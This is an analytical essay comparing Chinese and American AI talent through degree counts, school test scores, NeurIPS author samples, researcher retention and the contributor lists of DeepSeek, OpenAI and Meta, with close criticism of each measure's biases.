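Degree counts include everyone who graduates, so they avoid the problem of relying on a small team. According to 凤凰网, Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and American universities awarded about 500,000, a ratio of 3.4 to 1.

China's lead in total degrees is due entirely to its larger population. In 2020 China had about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 330 million, so China awarded roughly 1,200 degrees per million people and the United States 1,500. The total is still the better guide to how many engineers a country's companies can hire, but a large total is not enough to put a country on Stanford HAI's chart. India also produces a very large number of engineers and does not appear there.

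Comparisons of degree counts can depend as much on definitions as on population. In 2005 American newspapers and politicians often repeated that China was graduating 600,000 engineers a year and the United States 70,000. Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University found that the Chinese total included two- and three-year diplomas as well as four-year degrees. They estimated that in 2004 China awarded about 350,000 four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology, and the United States about 137,000. This reduced the ratio from more than eight to one to about two and a half to one. Today's totals also depend on definitions. The American figure rises by about half if it includes psychology and the social sciences, as the National Science Foundation's usual definition does, and the Chinese figure includes civil and mining engineers who will never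 work on AI.

Doctorates are closer to the work of research. In 2021, Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that American universities awarded about 18,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2000, twice as many as Chinese universities. By 2019 China awarded about 49,000 and the United States about 34,000, and they projected 77,000 and 40,000 for 2025. The United States was still well ahead per head in 2019, with about 100 doctorates per million people against China's 35.

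If the American total leaves out foreign students, China's lead in Zwetsloot and colleagues' projection for 2025 widens from about two to one to more than three to one. But most Chinese students who earn doctorates in the United States stay there. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. It puts the rate for more recent graduates at about 83 per cent. Counting only American citizens therefore understates the supply available to American laboratories, though the understatement is slowly shrinking.

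China passed the United States in annual doctorates in 2007, but American companies still had the best models in 2026. Doctorate counts could still predict leadership after a delay, as conference counts could, because new doctorates add slowly to the existing stock of researchers. If the delay is about twenty years, the effect should appear within the next few years.

Income also matters, because two countries with equal numbers of doctorates may have very different budgets for salaries and compute, a rival explanation discussed later. American output per head in 2020 was about six times China's at market exchange rates. But wealth and a highly trained population are not enough by themselves. Stanford HAI reports that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, yet Switzerland had no notable model in 2025 and Singapore is not on the chart of notable models.

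### School tests and economic growth

International school tests sample ordinary pupils, so team coaching and university admissions can't distort them much. The best known is PISA, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds. In the 2022 round, 41 per cent of pupils in Singapore reached the top two levels in mathematics, as did 32 per cent in Taiwan and 23 per cent in both Japan and South Korea. The OECD average was 9 per cent, and the figure for the United States was 7 per cent. These scores predict AI leadership poorly, since the United States leads the field despite its below-average result.

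Multiplying by population makes the comparison look more sensible, because a big country with a mediocre average can have more strong pupils than a small country with an excellent one. The United States has around four million 15-year-olds, so 7 per cent is about 280,000 top scorers in each year group. South Korea has about 100,000 top scorers among around 450,000 15-year-olds, and Singapore has perhaps 16,000 top scorers.

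China's position is harder to judge because its 2018 entry covered only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, four rich areas with about 180 million people. In those areas, 44 per cent of pupils were top scorers in mathematics. That figure cannot be applied to the rest of the country, but even if the other provinces had no top scorers, these four areas would probably have had more than the United States.

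Test averages from poorer countries can also mislead because they may leave out many teenagers. Vietnam averaged 511 in mathematics in 2012, against 481 for the United States, which surprised many people given Vietnam's income. But the sample represented only about 56 per cent of Vietnamese 15-year-olds, because many of the others had left school. Those who had left would probably have scored lower.

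The economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann make the strongest case that test scores matter to nations. In a 2012 article, they combined mathematics and science test scores from 1964 to 2003 for 50 countries and compared them with economic growth from 1960 to 2000. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, after accounting for starting income and years of schooling. Those two factors alone explained about a quarter of the differences in growth. Adding test scores raised that to about three quarters, and years of schooling then no longer mattered.

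Hanushek and Woessmann also asked whether a country needs good basic education or a talented elite, and both seemed to help. An extra ten percentage points of pupils with basic skills was associated with 0.3 percentage points more economic growth a year, and an extra ten points of top scorers with 1.3 points more. The increase in top scorers would be harder to achieve, since few countries had even 10 per cent of pupils in that group.

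Hanushek and Woessmann tried several ways to rule out the possibility that rich countries score higher because they can afford better schools. In one, they found that immigrants working in the United States earned more if they had been educated in high-scoring countries, while immigrants from the same countries who had been educated in America did not. That is decent evidence that schooling itself raises skills that employers pay for. The link between test scores and growth is less secure. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye pointed out in 2017 that many of the tests came after much of the growth they were supposed to explain. When they compared scores with growth in the following years, the relationship was weak.

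Even if Hanushek and Woessmann are right, economic growth is not the same as leadership in a technology. Much of the growth in their data came from poorer countries adopting methods that already existed elsewhere, and the benefit of having more top scorers was largest in countries with the most catching up to do. Skilled workers helped South Korea and Taiwan catch up very quickly. The United States fits the theory less well because it grew faster than its scores predicted. Hanushek and Woessmann suggest that open markets, strong universities and skilled immigrants made up the difference.

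## Where leading AI researchers studied and where they work

Conference authors already do AI research, whereas contest teams and degree totals describe people years before they could build an AI model. One count samples NeurIPS authors from 2019, 2022 and 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, the share working in China rose from about a tenth to two fifths, while the share working in the United States fell from nearly three fifths to a third.

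### Three samples of one conference

The series began at MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied China's economy. According to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*, MacroPolo's Joy Dantong Ma found that around 100 authors in 2009, 14 per cent of the total, had first degrees from Chinese universities. By 2018 nearly 1,000 did, about a quarter of the total.

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the first full edition, randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019. Researchers used LinkedIn and personal or university websites to record where each of the 675 authors took a first degree, did graduate study and worked at the time. The second edition, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered the 2022 conference. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at the Carnegie Endowment.

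| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

The first edition counted graduate students as working at the institutions where they studied. The share of researchers with American first degrees fell from 20 per cent in 2019 to 13 per cent in 2025.

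Ma and Yang kept MacroPolo's definitions but took career histories from OpenReview profiles. Stan reports that AI coding tools processed the entries and people checked the results. This let Ma and Yang cover far more authors than MacroPolo did, 10,280 by 凤凰网's figure, or 40 per cent of the total.

The larger sample leaves little sampling error. Authors of the same paper often work in the same place, so the 675 authors in the 2019 sample provide less information than 675 authors chosen independently. The American share that year, 59 per cent, could be off by four to seven percentage points through chance alone. With more than 10,000 authors, the equivalent error is one or two points.

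A larger sample can still be biased, because authors who list every step from first degree to current job may differ from those who leave gaps. For example, if Chinese doctoral students complete their profiles more diligently than American professors, the sample will overstate China's share.

In 2026 The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 per cent of them worked at Chinese organisations and 32 per cent at American ones. About 51 per cent had begun their careers in China and 12 per cent in America, and 68 per cent of the Chinese-trained authors had stayed in China. The American and retention figures nearly match Carnegie's. China is ahead in both analyses, but its shares are four and six points lower in The Economist's. Chance explains at most about four points in a sample of that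 size, so the OpenReview profiles may slightly over-represent Chinese-trained authors.

Sources also disagree on the 2022 figures. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie's figures as 46.4 per cent for the United States and 27.1 for China, but Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give 42 and 28 per cent for the same edition. They differ possibly because some of these tallies count researchers by where they work and others by where their employer is headquartered, so staff at an American company's Beijing laboratory could be counted under either country. The American decline since 2022 is therefore twelve points or eight, depending on the starting figure.

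### Home-grown and imported researchers

Similar shares of the authors in the Carnegie sample work in China and the United States, but the two groups differ greatly in where they studied. Of every 100 authors, 57 took their first degree in China, and 69 per cent of those, or about 39, work there. In all, 41 of every 100 authors work in China, so only one or two of them took their first degree elsewhere.

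Of every 100 authors, 13 took their first degree in the United States, and 89 per cent of those, about 12, stayed to work there. In all, 34 of the 100 work in the United States, so the other 22, about two thirds, took their first degree abroad. The Economist found almost the same split in its own sample, in which 35 per cent of authors at American institutions had an American first degree and another 35 per cent had a Chinese one.

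The United States already depended on foreign-trained researchers in 2019, when only 31 per cent of researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the country. MacroPolo found that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75 per cent of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2022, up from 58 per cent in 2019, while the share from all other countries fell from 42 per cent to 25 per cent.

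China's gain since 2022 came about equally from educating a larger share of authors and from retaining a larger share of those it educated. Its share of first degrees rose from 46 to 57 per cent, and its retention rate rose from 57 to 69 per cent. Together, these changes raised the number of authors who took their first degree in China and work there from 26 in every 100 to 39. The rise in first degrees alone would have raised it to 32 or 33, and the rise in retention alone to about 32.

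China's retention rate rose between 2022 and 2025, but the number of Chinese-trained researchers working abroad probably rose too. They made up about 20 of every 100 authors in 2022 and about 18 in 2025, while the conference's main track grew from 2,671 accepted papers to 5,290. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number of Chinese-trained researchers abroad rose by about 75 per cent and the number in China roughly tripled. This fits Ma and Yang's finding that the Chinese-trained share of researchers in the United States rose by four percentage points.

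MacroPolo once asked what would happen if the United States sent home every researcher of Chinese origin. On the 2019 figures, the United States would have lost 29 per cent of its leading researchers and China would have more than doubled its own. That would have put about 42 per cent of leading researchers in the United States and 28 per cent in China, the same shares that Sheehan and Zhuang report for 2022. Growth inside China had produced the balance that MacroPolo presented as the result of an extreme policy, in three years and without expulsions.

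Other countries have had mixed results. South Korea keeps 77 per cent of its researchers, second only to the United States, and its technical university KAIST rose twelve places to third in the Carnegie ranking of institutions. The National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th. Europe keeps only 60 per cent of its researchers, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have both dropped out of the top 30. India lost nearly all its leading researchers in 2019 and kept one in five by 2022, but its share of the world total then fell by two points. Such rankings are most useful for showing which countries could staff a laboratory if one were funded.

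### People abroad and people on the move

The best-known number in the Carnegie study is the ratio of Chinese researchers in America to American researchers in China, which is 30 to 1 and was 46 to 1 in 2022. Ma and Yang present it as a balance of talent flows. The summary of the Straits Times article *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes it as one researcher going to China for every 30 who went the other way.

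For every researcher with an American first degree now working in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States. This ratio includes researchers regardless of when they moved, so a professor who left Beijing in 1998 counts as much as a student who left last year. Suppose 3,000 Chinese researchers live in America and 100 Americans live in China. If 100 Chinese researchers arrive in America each year and 150 go home, the ratio after a year is still 29.5 to 1, even though more researchers are returning to China than leaving it.

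The same applies to the "net gain" of 2,145 researchers that Ma and Yang report for the United States in 2025 and the net loss of 1,729 for China. Both numbers are close to the number of authors working in the country minus the number who took their first degree there. Of the 10,280 authors, about 3,520 work in the United States and about 1,340 took their first degree there, a difference of 2,180. For China the difference is about −1,690. Rounding in the published percentages can account for the remaining gaps. The figures therefore cover everyone in the sample who ever left or arrived, not just those who moved in 2025.

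The 30 to 1 ratio also depends on very few people. If about 35 per cent of the researchers working in America are Chinese-trained, as in The Economist's sample, there are some 1,200 of them, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies about 40 American-trained researchers in China. Ten more would make the ratio 24 to 1, and ten fewer would make it 40 to 1. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so its ratio of 46 to 1 probably depended on a handful of people, and the drop from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of any change. The 40 may not all be Americans either, since they would include a student from Shanghai who went to college in California and then returned home.

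Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were studying or working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Fewer than 2 per cent a year had left for China, despite the pandemic, prosecutions of Chinese scientists in the United States and repeated threats to student visas. With a sample of 100, the true share staying could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent, which is still high. Because they classified institutions by headquarters, someone who had moved to an American company's office in Asia would count as having stayed.

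Of the 87, 41 work in companies, 40 are professors and six are still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China in 2023 and set up Moonshot AI, which made the best open-weight model of late 2026. A retention rate counts Yang as just one of the 87 because it treats researchers as interchangeable. That is reasonable for staffing a university department but much less so for predicting who will found a frontier laboratory.

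The follow-up covers only people who were already in America in 2019, so it cannot show how many newcomers are arriving. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of talented Chinese students now never leave China, and the retention figures support this view. The Economist also found that, among Chinese researchers who took graduate degrees abroad, the share who had gone back to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025.

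The 28 per cent return rate and the finding that 87 out of 100 people stayed differ partly because they cover different groups. The Economist looked at all foreign graduate degrees, whereas the follow-up covered only the United States. The Economist's sample also included people who had just graduated, when moving is easiest. Sampling from NeurIPS may explain some of the gap too, because it misses researchers who stop publishing. Suppose that of 100 Chinese researchers with American doctorates, 15 return to university posts in China and 85 stay. If 30 of those who stay join companies that do not publish, the next NeurIPS sample can include at most 70 of the group. If all 70 appear, the measured return rate would be 21 per cent, even though only 15 per cent had returned.

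The Economist projects that leading researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028 if the trend continues. Extending the change since 2022 would leave the United States with about 22 per cent of authors. American-trained researchers alone supply about 11 or 12 points, so the share trained elsewhere would have to halve in three years. Departures at the pace found in the follow-up could not cause that drop. The number of authors in China would have to rise fast enough to shrink the American share even if American numbers held steady or grew. That has happened before, but a straight line through three data points is weak evidence that it will happen again.

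### Whether conference authors are the right people to count

All of this depends on NeurIPS authors being a fair sample of the people who matter for frontier AI. Ma and Yang call them the "Navy Seals" of the field and argue that they are the most likely to push the technology forward. Using one conference makes the years comparable, but it may not represent both countries equally well. The Economist noted that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-model companies are more willing to publish, whereas America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories.

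The best evidence on what happens to researchers who join companies comes from the United States and other Western countries. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, linked the publications of about 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles. Between 2005 and 2020, the share of new doctoral graduates working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM three years after graduating rose from 5 to 11 per cent, while the share in universities fell from 61 to 47 per cent.

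Talented people might both publish more and prefer companies, so Miserocchi and colleagues looked for a case in which luck decided who published. They used the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes its rejected submissions and referees' scores. Among 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, they compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

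Five years later, those who moved were publishing about 57 per cent fewer papers than researchers who had taken permanent-track university posts, and 46 per cent fewer papers on AI. By a rough calculation, about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. Because a paper at a leading conference makes a researcher more likely to take a job in which they publish less, a count of authors misses some of the best researchers.

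Miserocchi and colleagues warn that the fall in publishing may look too large if researchers wrote more than usual just before moving to attract an offer. They also found that movers produced more highly cited AI papers after joining the companies, so the most influential work was still being published. Researchers who publish less can also remain in the NeurIPS count, since one paper a year is enough to be included. However, the estimates probably understate secrecy at today's frontier laboratories, because the career data end in 2023, most of the AI papers predate large language models, and the six companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The profiles' coverage of China is too limited to give a comparable figure for Chinese companies.

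A modest amount of secrecy would be enough to reverse the ranking. There are 34.2 authors in America for every 40.6 in China, so the two countries would be level if one in six leading researchers in America never appeared at NeurIPS and everyone in China did. In the follow-up, almost half of the Chinese researchers who stayed in America worked for companies. If that share holds for researchers in America generally, China's lead disappears once a third of the company researchers stop publishing at NeurIPS. Chinese companies have secrets too, so the real threshold is somewhat higher. Even so, nobody can tell from NeurIPS alone which country has more of the best researchers.

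Company research still appears at the conference, though Google fell from first place in the Carnegie ranking to below third. KrASIA cites data from AI World, a group affiliated with a European think tank, in which Google ranks second, after Tsinghua, among the affiliations of authors accepted in 2025. The difference suggests that the method of counting matters a great deal.

Being a NeurIPS author has also become a less exclusive measure of "elite" status. MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20 per cent of AI researchers because the conference accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. That rate has been fairly steady, at 21.6 per cent in 2019, 25.6 in 2022 and 24.5 in 2025, but it covers only submitted papers, and submissions have grown. Xiamen University's *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research* (2025) gives the number of submissions as 21,575, about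 three times the total that the 2019 figures imply. Registrations doubled from 13,000 to about 26,400 over the same period, according to NeurIPS (2025). Author lists also grew, from about four names a paper in MacroPolo's first sample to between six and seven in The Economist's. Much of China's rise took place while NeurIPS authorship was becoming more common.

Earlier editions found that China's position was weaker at the highest levels. MacroPolo (2019) sorted 2018 papers by quality and found that Chinese researchers accounted for about 9 per cent of the most elite work but about 25 per cent of the tier below. In 2022, far more of the top 2 per cent of authors worked in the United States than in any other country. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and KrASIA notes that a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers of 2025.

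Broader counts show China further ahead. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* describes a report that credits China with 30,000 active AI researchers and, in 2024, as many publications as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union together. Digital Science counts 51,000 researchers, and students probably explain the difference. The Economist reports from Digital Science's data that 47 per cent of China's researchers are students, against about 30 per cent in the West. Without students, Digital Science's count for China would be about 27,000.

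Secrecy and career incentives both make China look stronger than it is. Together they could plausibly account for its lead in 2025, but not for most of its gain since 2019, even with a generous allowance for secret laboratories. In 2019 America had more than five leading researchers for each one in China. If that were still the true ratio, more than four out of five of America's top researchers would have to be missing from the NeurIPS counts, even if the counts included all of China's. The staff lists that some laboratories publish with their models are much shorter, but they include people whom conference counts miss.

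## Who built particular models: the staff lists of AI labs

AI companies often publish a list of contributors with a new model. These lists are more closely tied to frontier work than conference papers are, because they name the people who worked on a model that outsiders can test, including engineers who have not published for years. But each list covers a single company, so it is a case study, not a sample of a country's researchers.

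Companies also choose whom to credit. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) sorts contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek's papers by role. The December 2024 report on V3, a general-purpose model, names 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 handled business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. DeepSeek's first paper, eleven months earlier, listed 53 people from outside the research teams as contributors but not authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. A longer author list can therefore mean that a company hired more people or that it gave credit more freely.

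### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, a master's student, then traced the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a free catalogue that gives each researcher an identity number and builds a career history from the institutions listed on their papers. They found profiles for 211 of them and career histories for 201. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution (2026) published an update covering seven papers.

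| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
| Careers wholly in China | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, 31-person Key Team | 501 | about 1,200 |

The percentages leave out everyone whose career is unknown, and that group grew from 10 per cent of authors to 24 per cent. In the update, the share with wholly Chinese careers would be 41 per cent if all 85 missing people had worked abroad and 65 per cent if none had. The higher end is more likely, because the missing people are probably junior staff, who have had little time to work abroad. In the 2025 study, the ten authors who had a profile but no listed institution averaged 4.4 publications, which suggests they were junior.

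The update also reports that 70.3 per cent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and it presents this as a failure of American institutions to keep the people they train. But everyone in the group had worked on a Chinese company's models, so most of them were bound to be in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students go to America, 900 stay, and 20 of the 100 who return join DeepSeek. A researcher who studied only DeepSeek's staff would find that all 20 had returned and might conclude that America keeps nobody, when in fact it kept 90 per cent. Measuring retention requires starting with the people who went abroad, as Sheehan and Zhuang did when they found that 87 of 100 had stayed.

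The same problem affects the finding that a long stay in America did not make people less likely to return. Only 13 authors had spent five years or more there, and people who settled there permanently were unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper.

The Key Team is the 31 people who are authors of every paper. Membership depends heavily on DeepSeek's June 2024 paper on a coding model, because only its 39 authors could qualify. Ten of the 18 people whom DeepSeek named as core contributors to R1 are not in the Key Team. Length of service is a reasonable sign of importance, but being named a core contributor is probably a better one.

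### Careers that belong to someone else

OpenAlex has to decide which papers belong to which person, which is difficult when many people share a name. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked OpenAlex against the known papers of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. Of the Chinese scholars, 72 had no identity number and 87 had more than one. In all three regions, many of the papers filed under a scholar's number belonged to somebody else. They also found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhiguo Zhang, probably belonging to three different people.

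Zhao and Chen tested authors in leading journals, so the error rate for young AI engineers could be higher or lower. Users have found the same fault in other fields. Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, a post to OpenAlex's user forum, describes a paper on metal alloys whose author's record also included a biomedical researcher's work.

The records of DeepSeek's authors show signs of the same confusion. Zegart and Johnston name Minghua Zhang as one of the most influential researchers with long American experience, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University and the State University of New York. Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* describes a climate scientist who joined the university in 1988 and became dean of its school of marine and atmospheric sciences. He may not be the person in OpenAlex's record, but it seems much more likely that a DeepSeek author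 was mistakenly matched to him than that he also worked at DeepSeek.

Two other cases conflict with College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, a blog post based on a manual search of personal websites, LinkedIn and similar pages. The post lists Zhenda Xie with a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China, a doctorate from Tsinghua and an internship at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Zegart and Johnston give Xie eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a society for optics researchers. They also list DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among people who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas the post records two degrees from Zhejiang University and no study abroad.

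The American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre and a maker of fuel cells. Fifteen authors supposedly held American posts in 2025, including some at a children's hospital and a drug company. A few may have changed careers, but mistaken identity is the simpler explanation for most.

Such errors mostly make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so the estimate that about half have never worked outside China is probably low. One bias works in the other direction, because OpenAlex infers careers from papers. Someone who took a taught master's degree in London and first published in Beijing would appear to have stayed in China throughout.

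The Key Team's figures suggest that the database itself changed between the studies. The 2025 study counts 31 people who are authors of all five papers it covers, and the update counts 31 who are authors of all seven. Anyone who is an author of all seven must also be an author of the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. Yet 14 of the 28 with known careers had worked only in China in the 2025 study, and only 10 of the 31 had in the update. It is unlikely that at least four people took up posts abroad while they were still working on DeepSeek's models. The update also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, but the original paper gives 501. Changes of a few percentage points between the two studies therefore can't establish a trend.

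### Did the people with American experience matter most?

Zegart and Johnston call the authors with American affiliations central to DeepSeek's work. The update describes these authors as the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations. If Zegart and Johnston are right, DeepSeek depended on American training even though most of its staff had none.

Citations are poor evidence for this. If a DeepSeek engineer is wrongly matched with an established American scientist, the engineer gets both an American affiliation and the scientist's citations, so mistakes alone would make the American group look distinguished. A few people also account for much of the difference. In the 2025 study, nine authors who had spent at least five years in America averaged 4,541 citations. The other 40 authors with American affiliations averaged about 1,650, compared with about 2,200 for all 49. Even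 1,650 is more than twice the average for authors with no American affiliation, but Zhang and Xie are two of the three long-stayers the study names.

DeepSeek's success also raises its authors' citation counts. A paper cited 500 times adds 500 to the total of each of its 200 authors, including those who labelled data. The update acknowledges that the rise in the median from 249 to 681 partly reflects the field's interest in the company's 2025 papers. A fair measure of the talent DeepSeek started with would count only citations to work its staff published before joining.

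The jobs people did are better evidence, and they don't support the claim. Of the 28 Key Team members with known careers, eight (29 per cent) had an American affiliation, compared with 24 per cent of all authors, a difference of about one person. The blog College Towns found the universities of 12 of R1's 18 core contributors, and all 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. Even if two of the other six had studied in America, most of the core team would still be home-trained. The Economist reports that none of the 18 had a foreign degree.

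College Towns also looked at staff who had left the company and at the people who wrote two papers on models that handle images. In total, it found where 22 people had studied. Only two had foreign degrees, one from Monash University in Australia and the other from the University of Texas at Austin.

Foreign influence reached DeepSeek in other ways. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, earned his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in a joint programme with Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Several of the staff's doctoral advisers had also worked there, although most of the advisers had earned all their degrees in China. DeepSeek's engineers could also read American laboratories' published research. The staff's careers show that a company can manage without foreign degrees, but not that DeepSeek could have managed without foreign research.

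### The lists from OpenAI and Meta

American laboratories depend far more on foreign training, though estimates vary with who is counted. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent had at least one Chinese degree. According to a Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA, Chinese graduates made up 38 per cent of leading researchers at American institutions in 2022.

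Part of the gap arises because the GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If only 207 of the 483 people listed were researchers and all 72 Chinese graduates were among them, the share would be 35 per cent, the same as The Economist found among NeurIPS authors at American institutions. The true number of researchers is probably higher, which would mean Chinese graduates were less common at OpenAI than at American universities and companies generally. Neither figure counts people who grew up in China but took all their degrees in America.

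The figures for Meta are very different. In the summer of 2025 the company announced a "superintelligence" laboratory and was reportedly offering rivals' staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Eight of the laboratory's first 12 recruits had degrees from universities in mainland China. Deedy Das, the investor who had counted olympiad medallists, then posted a leaked list of 44 team members, half of whom were described as from China.

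The shares for Meta's team (half) and OpenAI's contributors (15 per cent) are not comparable. The Meta list covers a small group of expensive recruits, and "from China" may refer to birth, citizenship or a first degree. The GPT-5 figure counts degrees among everyone who received credit. Even so, both lists show that American companies recruited Chinese-trained researchers for their most valuable projects. The Meta case also shows that spending money to assemble talent quickly does not guarantee a lead. More than a year later, Meta had none of the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index.

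Only one study directly compares an American and a Chinese laboratory. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 265 people credited on the safety report for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model released shortly before R1. The OpenAI group had a median of 338 citations and an average of 4,403, against 249 and 1,059 for DeepSeek. The median OpenAI researcher was therefore somewhat better cited than DeepSeek's, and the top researchers were far better cited. Zegart and Johnston emphasise that DeepSeek's Key Team had a higher median, 501, but this compares DeepSeek's most committed researchers with everyone on OpenAI's list. Their evidence does refute the idea that DeepSeek's staff were beginners, since half of them had at least 24 publications, although mistaken matches may have raised that number somewhat.

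### Selective classes and returning researchers

China's route from school contests to AI companies often runs through special university classes. Each year, about 260 pupils reach the national olympiad training squads and can enter university without sitting the ordinary entrance examination. The best-known computing class is Tsinghua University's Yao Class, founded in 2005 by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who had taught at Princeton. In 2017 Peking University opened a similar class named after Alan Turing, and in 2019 Tsinghua added one for AI.

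Several graduates of the Yao Class have started AI companies. Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu founded Megvii, which makes face-recognition software. Lou Tiancheng, an IOI gold medallist, co-founded the driverless-car company Pony.ai. Others went abroad, including Danqi Chen, another IOI gold medallist, who became a professor at Princeton.

These cases can't separate the effect of the teaching from the effect of choosing brilliant teenagers. Someone who was already an olympiad champion at 17 might well have founded a company after an ordinary degree. Nobody has published a test of the classes comparable to Agarwal and Gaulé's test of medals.

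The classes don't dominate the list of people who built R1 either. One core contributor, Ruoyu Zhang, studied at Yuanpei College, a selective college within Peking University. Another, Haowei Zhang, earned a first degree at Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, a provincial university far less famous than Tsinghua, and then a doctorate at Wuhan University. An employer who hired only from the top classes would have missed Haowei Zhang. Neither College Towns nor the Hoover studies recorded contest medals, so they can't show what share of the team had competed in olympiads.

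DeepSeek competes hard for students at leading universities. College Towns quotes the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who says the company holds recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities and allegedly offers promising candidates more than $1.3 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that nobody on the team behind V2, the model before V3, had returned from overseas. He said the world's top 50 experts might not be in China, but thought his company could train such people itself.

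Other Chinese companies recruit from abroad. Yonghui Wu left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Shunyu Yao, a Yao Class graduate with a Princeton doctorate, left OpenAI for Tencent the same year. A second Shunyu Yao, also a Tsinghua graduate, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind within weeks of that move, so a program that matched names could easily have treated the two men as one person.

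In April 2026 the Financial Times counted 30 or more returnees. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many people could have left. Scaling the Carnegie sample up to the whole conference gives around 3,000 Chinese-trained researchers working in America. At the return rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 50 of them would go back to China each year, so thirty returnees would not indicate an exodus. But if most of them held senior posts at a few leading laboratories, the loss could matter much more than losing the same number of typical researchers.

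Returnees who spoke to The Economist cited a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families. Some still thought America had the better research environment, and some complained of fierce competition and long hours in China. The state's Qiming Plan offers returning researchers research grants, help with housing and more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year. DeepSeek allegedly offers its most promising candidates more than ten times that amount, so company pay is probably the stronger attraction for the most sought-after people.

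### What follows from one successful team

If even one laboratory built a model near the frontier with staff who had almost no foreign degrees, then foreign-trained staff are not necessary to build one. DeepSeek is strong evidence of this, even after allowing generously for missing career records and misidentified staff.

Zegart and Johnston go further in their summary of the study for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), where they treat the company's success as a warning that human capital plays a crucial role and that America's talent advantage is shrinking. Good staff were surely necessary, but showing that they were the deciding input would require comparing DeepSeek with laboratories that had similar people and did worse, or different people and did as well. Many other Chinese companies hired graduates of Peking, Tsinghua and Zhejiang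 universities in the same years. DeepSeek also had a large stock of chips, a wealthy founder and unusual freedom to choose its own projects, and a list of names cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of staff quality.

Most of the staff lists that would settle the question are missing. Companies rarely publish long reports on models that fail, so the available lists come largely from successes. The best study would choose its laboratories in advance, rate their staff by what each person had published before joining, and check two years later whose models were strongest.

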